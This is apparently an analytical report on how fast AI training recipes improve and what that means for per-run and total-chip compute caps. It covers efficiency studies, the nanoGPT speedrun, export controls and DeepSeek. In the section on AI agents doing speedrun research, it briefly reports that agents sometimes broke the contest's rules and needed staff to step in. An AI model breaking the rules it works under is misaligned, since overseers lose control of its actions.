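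GPT-4, from March 2023, is at 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 is at 2.65. The best available models have improved by about 0.55 units a year, with an interval of 0.45 to 0.67. To find out how much of that came from software, the study uses the equation

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

Here k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the recipe. Models in the same family share a recipe but differ in compute, so the slope within a family gives k. Only Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families had enough data, with four models each. Their average k is 0.168. With that value, b rose by about 0.3 units a year among the most capable models, excluding those the researchers knew to be distilled.

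At equal training compute, models gain about 0.3 units a year, with a plausible range of 0.1 to 0.5. The central estimate is a little over half the frontier's growth rate. At 0.3 units a year, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would take three and a half years, compared with just under two at the frontier's pace. It would take about two years at the top of the range and more than ten at the bottom.

When the study's units are converted into METR's time horizon, a gain of 0.3 units a year triples the horizon annually, and 0.55 units multiplies it by 7.6. Whitfill and colleagues likewise estimated, using their time-horizon model, that a per-run cap would leave about half the previous growth. The agreement is encouraging, but both calculations rely partly on the Llama 3.1 models.

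The same data give the fall in compute at fixed capability: e^(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold a year. This figure is much less certain, because it depends heavily on which family supplies k:

| Family used to estimate k | k | Capability gained per year at fixed compute | Yearly fall in compute at fixed capability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5-fold |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4-fold |
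| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20-fold |

The gain at fixed compute varies by a factor of about 1.5, and the fall in compute by a factor of five. If extra compute helps less than people thought, software must account for more of the observed progress, so b has to rise faster. Matching that rise with compute alone would then take far more of it, since each extra FLOP helps less. The effect of a fixed per-run cap is therefore easier to estimate than the rate at which a government would have to lower it. (Even so, the 95 percent interval for the gain in the Llama 2 row runs from 0.05 to 0.47.)

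A more direct check needs no value for k. At each of 19 levels of training compute, the researchers took models within a factor of about 1.4 of that level and measured how fast the best scores rose. The results ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year, with a median of 0.4. Close to 10^24 FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft agreement, the gain was 0.3 units a year, although each estimate there used only four to seven models. The researchers consider these figures less reliable than their main result.

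Another check compares two OpenAI models trained with equal compute, GPT-3 and the newer gpt-oss-20b. Epoch AI calculates that gpt-oss-20b's higher MMLU score corresponds to an efficiency gain of two- to fivefold a year.

### Where the figure of 60 comes from

Barnett's range of 3 to 60, published in August 2026, comes from earlier estimates. The low end is the text-prediction result. The high end is from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025), a blog post by Aaron Scher, who is also first author on MIRI's draft agreement. Scher drew lines through the most compute-efficient models released between March 2023 and September 2025, and measured capability with an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that averages ten benchmarks.

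The lines for different scores on the index gave rates from 2.1-fold to 30,000-fold a year, with a median of 16-fold. Scher also averaged the logarithms of the rates, weighting each score by judgement, and got 57-fold, which is rounded to 60 in the title.

That average depends heavily on the 30,000-fold line, which is for models scoring at least 45. Without it, the same weighting gives about 25-fold. The line starts with xAI's Grok 3, which used an enormous amount of compute. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less, but training methods had not improved that much in a week. One commenter suspected that Grok 3 and another very large model, Llama 3.1-405B, accounted for the whole result. Scher reran the analysis without them and still got 44-fold, with the median unchanged at 16, and the commenter withdrew the objection.

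Scher's overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200. The commenter thought the median was somewhat high but agreed that threefold was too low for this kind of progress. Scher predicted that matching one particular DeepSeek model a year later would take 20 times less compute, and the commenter predicted about 13 times less.

In Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho gives a best guess of tenfold, a judgement based on all these studies. It is higher than most of the equation-based results, partly because Ho wants it to include post-training. Ho adds that this guess might change from one day to the next.

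### Catching up and moving ahead

Most of Scher's disagreement with the threefold estimate is about what to measure. Scher measures how quickly developers can match a capability that somebody has already achieved. Developers who are catching up have advantages that a developer at the frontier lacks. They know the capability is possible, may know roughly how it was achieved, and can train on the stronger model's outputs.

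Either rate can apply under a per-run cap, depending on where the cap is set. MIRI's cap is lower than the training compute of several existing models, so if its research ban failed, developers would be catching up, perhaps at Scher's rate of 16- or 20-fold a year, until the best new model matched the best old one. If the cap is set at the size of the largest run so far, there is no stronger model to learn from, and the slower frontier rate probably applies from the start. Epoch AI notes that if nobody has trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, distillation reduces the compute needed to match the best model but doesn't let a new run of 10^25 FLOP surpass it.

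In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, including distilled models changes the estimated yearly fall in compute only from sixfold to fivefold. But developers often don't disclose whether they used distillation, so the group meant to exclude distilled models probably contained some. Scher sees no reason to exclude them from a measure of catching up, since developers will normally use existing models to train new ones.

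### Better data, post-training and longer thinking

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, but their designs are fairly similar. If training had become ten times as efficient each year, it would have become about a million times as efficient over that period. This is one reason Epoch AI suspects that better data accounts for most of the gain. Ho and colleagues could not separate better data from algorithms that use data better, so their threefold figure includes both.

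Companies now buy and generate training data aimed at the tasks they want models to do well. This should raise scores in mathematics and coding much more than it improves prediction of Wikipedia articles, which is probably one reason estimates from recent benchmarks are higher. Some of the gain may be specific to the tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compares benchmarks that AI companies publicize with ones they don't, and finds that models do 0.12 units better on the publicized ones. That would be almost five months of progress at fixed compute, but the difference is not statistically significant.

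Post-training is harder to account for. Ho and colleagues leave it out, while the benchmark studies include its effect on scores but mostly omit its compute. Scher thinks post-training used less than a tenth as much compute as pre-training for the vast majority of the models, though not for Grok 4. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the first reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering, improved results on some science and mathematics benchmarks by as much as a roughly tenfold increase in training compute would have. A study that covers the months when these models appeared will therefore find faster progress than one that ends in 2023.

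Reasoning models also use more compute each time they answer. Scher compares two Alibaba models released seven and a half months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, used about a tenth of the training compute of Qwen2.5-72B and did better on the tests. But it cost more to run, because it needed many more tokens per answer at about the same cost per token. So some of the apparent improvement in training came from shifting compute to inference.

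Scher doesn't consider this a major problem for assessing catastrophic risk, since using a model for a harmful task is usually cheap. In one paper, AI-written cyberattacks cost about $24 per success. The commenter replied that costs matter for the hardest tasks people currently use AI for. This trade matters a great deal for the choice between caps, because developers could keep making it under a per-run cap, while a stock cap would restrict it.

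### What it costs to run a model

The compute needed to run a model at a given level of performance also falls. Under a stock cap, the rate of this fall determines how many AI researchers the existing chips can support. In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues estimated the rate from the prices of models whose weights anyone can download. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, they found a 3.2-fold fall per year (90 percent interval 1.5 to 6.8) for a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions.

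Tadepalli's estimate, from October 2026, is the newest. It combines that result with three estimates of yearly gains in training efficiency: 2.7-fold from the text-prediction study, 2.5-fold from image recognition, and 1.1-fold for the part of language-model progress that doesn't depend on scale. The combined figure is 2.5-fold a year, with a range of about 1.5 to 7.5. The price data end in November 2025, though, and the training studies are older.

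*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three well-known estimates of how quickly efficiency improves. Ho and colleagues found a halving time of 8 months for training compute, Dario Amodei of Anthropic guessed 6 months, and Gundlach and colleagues found 7.5 months for running models. The similar figures don't confirm one another, because one is a guess and the other two measure different kinds of efficiency.

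### How the choice of threshold changes the answer

Image recognition provides a simple example of how much the method matters. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, calculated how fast the compute needed for a given accuracy falls on ImageNet, a test in which models label photographs. The yearly factors follow from their halving times:

| Accuracy | Halving time of the compute needed | Fall in compute per year |
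|---:|---:|---:|
| 60% | 7.72 months | 2.9-fold |
| 70% | 7.46 months | 3.0-fold |
| 80% | 6.71 months | 3.5-fold |
| 84% | 5.35 months | 4.7-fold |
| 88% | 0.67 months | about 250,000-fold |

An early design can reach 60 percent with a bit more compute, so newer designs save only a moderate amount. At 88 percent, close to the best result at the time, an early design might need an almost unlimited amount, so nearly all the improvement counts as better software. Erdil and Besiroglu avoid choosing a threshold in their preferred estimate by fitting an equation to all the models. They find that the compute needed halves about every nine months, with an interval of 4 to 25 months.

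It would be unreasonable to expect compute requirements to fall 250,000-fold in a real year. But regulators usually worry about capabilities that are new or don't exist yet, which are at the difficult end of the scale. An average rate across easy and hard tasks could understate how fast compute requirements fall for those capabilities. Scher's lines have the same weakness as the thresholds here, and using several scores only partly corrects it.

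### Measured while compute was growing

All of these estimates come from years when developers were using more and more compute, so none directly measures progress under a binding cap. Ho and colleagues warn that better algorithms and larger runs arrived together, which makes their effects hard to separate. The data also lack the comparisons that would separate them. Epoch AI points out, for example, that nobody trained a model with ten times GPT-4's compute using only the methods of GPT-4's time.

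The figure of 0.3 units a year probably overstates the rate of improvement under a cap that has been in force for some time, even when the models compared were trained with equal compute. Someone who trained a model with 10^24 FLOP in 2025 could use methods that other developers had shown to work in much larger runs, and could distil from a model trained on far more compute. A per-run cap would stop the supply of new, larger teacher models, and a stock cap would also stop the growth in experiment compute.

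Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case where a better algorithm helps only if there is enough training compute to take advantage of it. Capability then eventually stagnates once compute stops growing, however good the algorithms become. The researchers also say past rates could be too low, because under a long-term limit developers might find algorithms that make ever better use of small training runs. University labs already do this to some extent, but the companies with the largest research budgets have had much less reason to try.

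In the year before Ho's review, capabilities kept improving without much growth in training compute. This may be the closest thing to a test of a cap so far, and it suggests that progress could continue for at least a while if individual training runs were capped. It is much weaker evidence about a cap on installed chips, because companies were still adding chips for research.

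## How much compute new recipes need: catalogues and experiments

A cap on chips or total compute slows the search for better recipes only if the search needs more compute than the cap leaves available. Researchers have studied how much it needs by adding up the compute used to develop past innovations, and by testing how much the same innovations help in models of different sizes.

### The compute behind 36 innovations

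Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pre-training innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models whose developers published a lot of detail about their training. The list includes only techniques the developers used in these models or their predecessors.

For each innovation, Barnett went back to the paper that introduced it and added up the FLOP of every model trained for that paper, including models that only tested a single design choice. Barnett also recorded the combined speed of the chips. Some examples, with that speed converted into H100s:

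| Innovation | What it does | FLOP used | Chip speed, in H100s |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into tokens | 9 × 10^18 | 0.02 |
| Transformer | Network architecture | 4 × 10^19 | 0.09 |
| RMSNorm | Keeps numbers inside the network in a stable range | 1.4 × 10^20 | 0.15 |
| FlashAttention | Computes the Transformer's central operation faster | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2.6 |
| ZeRO | Spreads a model's memory over many chips | negligible | 51 |

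These are small amounts. Eight H100s at 50 percent utilisation and 16-bit precision could repeat all the training in the Transformer paper in under three hours. ZeRO is one of nine innovations that needed almost no FLOP, because researchers could check them without training a whole model. A FLOP budget would therefore hardly have hindered ZeRO, but testing it took a large cluster, so a tight limit on each lab's chips could have stopped it.

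Barnett also finds that limiting each project to either GPT-2's training compute or eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and would combine them with other legal restrictions.

The compute used to develop innovations is rising, however. Among innovations that used more than a negligible amount, the FLOP used grew 2.5-fold a year, and across the whole catalogue the speed of the hardware used roughly doubled each year. If both trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and about a thousand H100s. Barnett thinks caps at those levels may slow progress. The growth doesn't prove that new ideas need more compute, since researchers with bigger clusters may just run bigger experiments.

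The totals leave out failed experiments, the earlier research that each innovation built on, and most of the later work to confirm that it still helps in large models. They also leave out post-training and anything companies kept secret. But researchers short of compute would use it more carefully, for example by stopping unpromising runs early.

A bigger limitation for someone choosing between caps is that the catalogue gives the size of single successful projects, whereas a national or worldwide cap would limit all projects together. If a cap allowed a stock of 100,000 H100-equivalents, 12,500 teams could have eight chips each. Almost every project in the table could still be run under that cap, but researchers could run fewer projects in total, and nobody knows how many failures they need for each success.

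Half of the innovations also may not account for half of the progress. Barnett counts byte-pair encoding and the Transformer as one innovation each, though their benefits may differ enormously.

### Testing innovations at two sizes

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a guest article in Epoch AI's newsletter, examines whether AI could keep improving on a frozen amount of compute. It draws on experiments from *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025). That paper distinguishes compute-independent innovations, which help at any scale, from compute-dependent ones, which help mainly in large training runs.

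The experiments added techniques one at a time to a small version of GPT-2 and trained each version for 50,000 steps. The gain from a technique compares the number of steps the original took with the number the new version needed to match the original's final prediction error. A gain of 2 means the new version needed half as many steps, and a gain below 1 means the technique made training less efficient.

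| Technique | Gain with about 50 million weights | Gain with about 110 million weights |
|---|---:|---:|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embeddings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| These three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Sanderson and colleagues call the first three techniques compute-independent and the last two compute-dependent. Because the first group improved even tiny models, they conclude that progress could continue if the world's compute stopped growing.

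That seems right, but the experiments only weakly support the rest of the classification. The combined gain of the "compute-independent" techniques fell by almost half when the model doubled in size. The compute-dependent ones went from harmful to roughly neutral, but were never tested at a scale where they helped. The large gains come from older papers. They are 20- to 50-fold for the Transformer and 7- to 11-fold for mixture-of-experts models, which run only part of the network for each token. Josephson's estimate that compute-dependent innovations account for perhaps 99 percent of the total gain therefore rests on those papers, and mostly on the figures for the Transformer.

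FlashAttention also shows that the type of cap affects which innovations are useful. It barely changed the FLOP needed, but it raised utilisation, which cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320. Under a cap on installed chips, that is equivalent to having about 50% more chips, while a developer with a fixed FLOP budget gains nothing.

### Where the 90 percent figure comes from

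The claim that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on scale comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by a group at MIT. The researchers trained three families of small language models in a range of sizes: LSTMs, Transformers with early design choices, and modern Transformers. The largest had 29 million weights, about 23,000 times fewer than DeepSeek-V3. They tuned each family separately and measured how fast its avoidable prediction error fell as training compute C rose:

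- LSTM: error proportional to C^(−0.067)
- Early Transformer: error proportional to C^(−0.089)
- Modern Transformer: error proportional to C^(−0.093)

The two Transformers improve at nearly the same rate, so the techniques that separate them give about the same small gain at every scale. The LSTM improves more slowly and falls further behind as compute grows. At equal error, the modern Transformer's compute advantage over the LSTM is proportional to C^0.39, where C is the Transformer's training compute, since 0.093 ÷ 0.067 ≈ 1.39. Each tenfold increase in C multiplies the advantage by about 2.4.

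The study's other scale-dependent innovation is a rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. The rule Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020 put too much compute into model size. The Chinchilla rule corrected this in 2022, and the correction matters more in larger runs.

Extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, at about 10^22 FLOP, the gains since the LSTM are:

- 352-fold from the switch to the Transformer
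- 3.7-fold from the Chinchilla rule
- 2.6-fold from everything else in the reconstruction

These gains multiply to about 3,360-fold. Because gains multiply, the study measures their shares on a logarithmic scale, where the first two make up 88 percent of the total.

The total is much less certain than the decimals suggest. If the difference between the Transformer's and the LSTM's exponents were 25 percent smaller or larger, with the measured results at 10^16 FLOP unchanged, the total would range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Epoch AI also objects that the study extrapolates across about five orders of magnitude of compute, and that scale-dependence may differ at larger scales. In all the researchers' variations, though, the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain.

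The 88 percent could be too low, because the study counts mixture-of-experts as a constant twofold gain. Forethought cites two papers in which the gain grows with compute, reaching 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP in one and 20-fold at 10^20 FLOP in the other.

For a per-run cap, the main consequence is that known recipes stop becoming more useful. Without a cap, the Transformer's lead over the LSTM kept growing for years after the Transformer was invented, simply because developers trained bigger models. Once a cap binds, that growth ends, and software efficiency rises only when someone finds a new recipe or a better use of an old one. A new recipe may also help less. If its advantage over today's methods grew with compute at the same rate as the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, it would be 15 times smaller in a run of 10^24 FLOP than in one of 10^27.

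A stock cap has this effect more gradually, since the largest run can keep growing for a while.

### Better data works in small models

Dwarkesh Podcast's *pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026, tested the effect of better data, which the MIT group didn't do. Patel and Han took a representative public model recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models using different combinations of recipe and text collection, with up to 10^19 FLOP per model, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

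Over the six years, better data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and better model recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. Changing both together reduced it 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold in total, well below the 44-fold expected from multiplying the two separate reductions. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found a similar overlap among model techniques, where separate gains that multiply to 21.7-fold gave only 7.9-fold in combination. Multiplying the gains measured for individual innovations can therefore greatly overstate progress.

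Patel and Han suspect that filtering training text helps small models most. A small model can't absorb much, so it benefits from a careful selection of text, while a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. Forethought cites a paper which finds that not filtering at all is best with enough compute.

This is a problem for a per-run cap, because the cap would keep developers at the scales where careful filtering helps most. They could also do the research with experiments that use little compute. But most of the collections in the study are selections from the same web crawl, and selecting from a fixed supply of text can bring only limited gains. The study didn't cover AI-generated data, which could extend the supply.

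Patel and Han also think that efficiency gains don't capture the full value of model research, because much of it stopped large runs from breaking down and so let developers use more compute. Under a low per-run cap, developers would have little use for more research of this kind.

### Could small tests have revealed the large gains?

An innovation may take few resources to invent but still need large experiments before anyone recognises its value. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argues that limits on compute would therefore make scale-dependent methods harder to discover as well as to use.

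The Kaplan rule is a good example, since the mistake arose partly because the original experiments used small models. By the MIT group's formula, the Chinchilla correction gives only a 1.2-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP, so a developer restricted to that scale could easily have missed it and would have lost very little. At 10^24 FLOP the gain is about 18-fold, which would have given a developer under MIRI's proposed cap good reason to find it.

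Small tests can also overstate how well an idea will work at larger scale. Epoch AI reports that Alex Paino, who helped pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, said many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". This is a serious problem for a developer planning a frontier run, but much less of one for a developer who may not train anything larger than the test.

Reasoning training may be a more important exception. It rewards a model for correct answers, so the model has to get some answers right before it can learn. Forethought thinks it probably works very poorly below some scale, though nobody has measured how its benefit depends on FLOP. Researchers limited to models as weak as GPT-2 might have tried it and given up.

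The MIT experiments are evidence that small tests can reveal a lot. The researchers detected the Transformer's steeper improvement in three days with eight V100s, GPUs two generations older than the H100. Even the smallest comparisons showed roughly an eightfold advantage. But the researchers already knew which architecture had won and had modern methods for tuning it. Their results also show that a small test can't reliably forecast how large the advantage will become.

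Sanderson and colleagues agree that researchers may often first identify compute-dependent innovations in small experiments. The remaining dispute is about how small those experiments can be. Davidson argues that researchers can extrapolate from small runs, but Josephson points out that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s. Tests of that size may be enough to recognise a compute-dependent innovation without a frontier run.

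If so, the per-run caps in the draft treaties would still allow runs more than large enough to discover new recipes. A run of 10^24 FLOP is about a million times larger than the largest runs in the MIT study. A stock cap would allow tests of the same size, but each would use chips that could have tested something else.

### Training records on eight GPUs

The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed prediction error as fast as possible on eight H100s. The contest began with the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, and contestants can change nearly everything about the recipe. The first record took about 10^19 FLOP at 50 percent utilisation.

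METR (2026) reviewed all 77 records from May 2024 to March 2026. Over that time, 36 contributors cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up on the same hardware.

Most of the speedup came early. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record was down to three minutes by January 2025. It had improved 15-fold in about eight months, but improved only twofold in the next fourteen (about 1.9-fold a year).

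The pace changed because the contestants caught up with published research. The first 20 records mostly applied methods that researchers had developed elsewhere, and only one of them contains a new idea. After that, contestants had to invent more for themselves, and a third of the later records contain a new idea. METR attributes 6.7-fold of the total to imported methods, 3.0-fold to methods that contributors adapted substantially, and 1.6-fold to ideas invented in the contest. A country under a tight cap could go through the same two phases if it stopped getting methods from research elsewhere.

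The only early invention was Muon, a new rule for adjusting a model's weights. Developers later used it in Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two frontier-scale models, so a contest on eight GPUs can produce a method that works in very large runs. Most of the progress came from shallow and moderate changes, such as switching to a faster software library, which account for about 21-fold of the 31-fold gain.

Training can take less wall-clock time because it needs fewer FLOP or because the chips run more efficiently. *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* finds that FLOP savings explain most of the speed-up, and estimates algorithmic progress at about 1.6-fold a year with data and model size fixed. Patel and Han's experiments gave nearly the same rate, although they varied the data.

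If recipes improved 1.6-fold a year, a shrinking cap would take almost ten years to fall from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP. If they improved threefold a year, it would take about four. Both rates come from pre-training runs of around 10^19 FLOP or less. They leave out post-training, distillation and AI-generated data, all of which a developer could use under a per-run cap, so the true rate under such a cap is probably higher.

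The contest also doesn't test a cap on total compute. It resembles a very strict per-run cap, in that each record attempt has to run on eight GPUs but contestants can make as many attempts as they can pay for. The record lists only successes, so it doesn't show how much compute the failures used.

### AI agents as recipe researchers

AI agents have been working on the speedrun too. In 2025, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* tested only whether they could reproduce 19 improvements that people had already made. By March 2026, four official records credited an agent alongside a person. METR judges all four improvements to be shallow or moderate, similar to other recent records. However, one of the agents noticed that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months, which no human contestant had spotted.

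Larger trials followed on a separate track of the contest, where contestants may change only the weight-adjustment rule and related settings, and the score is the number of training steps. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks of work in May by two agents, running Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The agents did about 10,000 training runs, using 14,000 hours of H200 time. The better agent reached the target in 2,930 steps, while the human record was 2,990.

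The agents were good at combining methods and tuning settings, but they depended on human ideas. When Prime Intellect, an AI company, required every idea to be new, the agents failed to improve the baseline. Staff stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check what an agent was working on, but sometimes because it had broken the contest's rules, got stuck on one method or needed a restart. Claude also kept stopping to ask for instructions.

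By August the human record had fallen to 2,600 steps, and Prime Intellect tried again with 18 models and no internet access. Its *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 runs, each on eight H200s. Claude Fable 5 went from 3,290 steps to 2,726 in just under nine days, which closed 82 percent of the gap to the human record. The next best model, Claude Opus 5, closed 54 percent. No run produced a fundamentally new method.

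The differences between models are more informative about caps than the record. Almost all the models found similar ideas, but the best ones learned more from their experiments. They repeated borderline tests instead of dismissing an idea after one failure, and they went back to rejected ideas when the rest of the recipe changed. Several also worked out that they could detect smaller improvements without using more compute by starting both versions from the same random seed. Fable 5 and Opus 5 stayed ahead even when Prime Intellect compared all models after the same number of experiments.

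So better researchers can partly make up for a shortage of experiment compute, as Davidson expected. It is unclear how far, because the runs vary a lot by chance and the task involves a tiny model with a quick, precise score. Patel and Han report that Ryan Greenblatt suggested automated researchers could also find improvements in training data by trial and error. If so, agents with modest hardware could make the kind of improvement that contributed most to the gains in Patel and Han's study.

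Every training run in this research is far too small to reach a per-run cap. An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so the sixteen H100s that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored could repeat the whole two-week campaign of May 2026 in about five weeks. A cap on the world's chips would limit the number of such campaigns, but the limit could be very loose. A stock of 100,000 H100s has enough chip-hours for about 60,000 such campaigns a year. The shortage would mainly constrain large training runs, because a single run of 10^27 FLOP takes as much compute as 40,000 campaigns.

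## Developers with fewer chips: export controls and DeepSeek

Since October 2022 the United States has banned sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, so Chinese developers have worked with far less compute than American ones. No government has capped the world's AI chips, and the Chinese developers' experience is the closest real example of working under a limit on installed chips, although it differs from a worldwide cap in two important ways.

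### China's stock kept growing

China has a small share of the world's AI compute, but its total has never been fixed. Since 2022, 72 percent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The estimates in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) imply that China had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. OpenAI alone had 1.7 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

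About a third of China's compute was probably smuggled. Epoch AI's central estimate of the smuggled compute is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Smugglers brought in about three times as much compute in 2025 as in 2024.

China is also making more of its own chips. Kyle Chan (2026), a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee that domestic chips made up 41 percent of China's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia had at least 90 percent before 2023. Chinese chips are still a small part of the world's supply. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the largest Chinese maker, to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. So China's stock of chips has grown, but its companies own a smaller share of the world's compute than they used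 to.

Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, which US rules generally allowed until recently. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* very roughly estimates the rented amount at between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. At the upper bound, Chinese developers would have had several times as much compute as China's own stock of chips suggests. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted this remote access (Tang 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*). Overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies must now identify their users.

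The legal limit on sales also changed early in 2026, when the US government began to license exports of chips just below the most advanced class. One condition is that total shipments to China stay below 50 percent of equivalent shipments to American users, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). This works like a share cap, since China's allowance rises when American companies buy more.

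Unlike a worldwide cap, the export controls also let research outside China continue without a limit. The combined computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. American developers could keep looking for better recipes on more and more hardware, and Chinese developers could learn from the results.

### How far behind Chinese models are

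Between 2023 and the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones on Epoch AI's capabilities index by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026).

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) instead finds that the gap has nearly closed. The American lead was 2.7 percent in March 2026, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026). These findings can be compatible, because a small difference in score may still take months to close. Scores can also bunch together when a test no longer separates the best models well.

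A lag of seven or eight months is about what one would expect if both countries had equally good recipes and China simply had less compute. Suppose Chinese developers always train with a seventh of the compute, which is roughly the ratio between the two countries' shares. Without a cap, effective compute at the frontier grows by a factor of about 5r a year, where r is the yearly improvement in recipes. The lag is the time it takes to grow sevenfold, or ln 7 ÷ ln(5r) years:

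| Compute relative to the leader | Lag at r = 3 | Lag at r = 10 |
|---|---:|---:|
| One-seventh | 8.6 months | 6 months |
| One-twentieth | 13 months | 9 months |
| One-hundredth | 20 months | 14 months |

The match is only suggestive, because a country's largest training runs may not be proportional to its chip stock, and rented chips could change the ratio a lot. But the table shows why a large shortage of chips can produce a fairly small lag, as long as good recipes spread and the frontier keeps moving.

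Export controls don't explain the whole lag either, because Chinese companies also have less money. Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. But DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has said that money was never the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) quotes this remark and predicts that the gap will widen as the controls take hold. Nine months later, CAISI measured a lag of eight months, which doesn't clearly show the gap widening yet.

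### DeepSeek-V3's final training run

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 after training it on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower connections between chips. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the final run took 2.788 million GPU-hours, or 57 days on that cluster. Josephson compares this with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 30.84 million hours on H100s, eleven times as many. In DeepSeek's tests, V3 beat other open models and did about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

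Nearly all of the difference comes from V3's mixture-of-experts design, which uses only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion weights for each token. Llama uses all 405 billion of its weights, again eleven times as many, and Meta trained it on a similar amount of text. At about 6 FLOP per active weight per token, training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

DeepSeek made several other changes:

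| Change | What it does |
|---|---|
| New load balancing | Adjusts after every step how tokens are distributed, so that no part of the network is overloaded |
| 8-bit arithmetic | Speeds up the calculations and saves memory by using less precise numbers |
| DualPipe | Moves data between chips while they are calculating, so they spend less time waiting |
| Multi-token prediction | Trains the model to predict more than one token ahead, which improves its test scores |
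| Multi-head latent attention | Compresses what the model stores about earlier text, mainly to make inference cheaper |

The engineering changes mattered because a mixture-of-experts model spreads its parts over many chips that must exchange a lot of data, which is especially hard over the H800's slow connections. Without DualPipe and similar work, DeepSeek would probably have lost some of the elevenfold saving to idle chips.

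Mixture-of-experts models were well known by then, and Meta had chosen the simpler design, so the comparison does not measure how much DeepSeek invented. Egan considers DeepSeek's efficiency consistent with the usual rate at which recipes improve.

### What the final-run figure leaves out

V3's final training run cost $5.576 million at a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. This figure excludes earlier research and the experiments DeepSeek used to choose the architecture, algorithms and data. DeepSeek had tested two of the main design features in its previous model, V2. It also used its R1-series reasoning models as teachers during V3's post-training, and the 5,000 GPU-hours reported for that stage don't include the compute used to train those models.

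Even this one cluster gave DeepSeek plenty of capacity for such work. Its 2,048 GPUs provide about 18 million GPU-hours a year, and the final run used 16 percent of that. If final runs take about a tenth of R&D compute, as Calero estimates from figures for another company, V3's full development took roughly 28 million GPU-hours. Meta's figure also covers only the final run, so these figures can't establish which company's research was more efficient overall.

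A per-run cap would apply to DeepSeek-V3's training run, which used 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about three times MIRI's proposed limit. A cap on installed chips would also restrict all the experiments that made such an efficient run possible.

### Newer Chinese models

DeepSeek followed V3 with R1 in January 2025, a little more than four months after OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model with similar performance. DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026 and V4.1-Flash in September. V4.1-Flash has 552 billion weights, fewer than V3. According to China Economic Review's *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model* (2026), the company says the model beats the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 on several benchmarks, and Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on some. DeepSeek's release list includes an updated version from 17 October.

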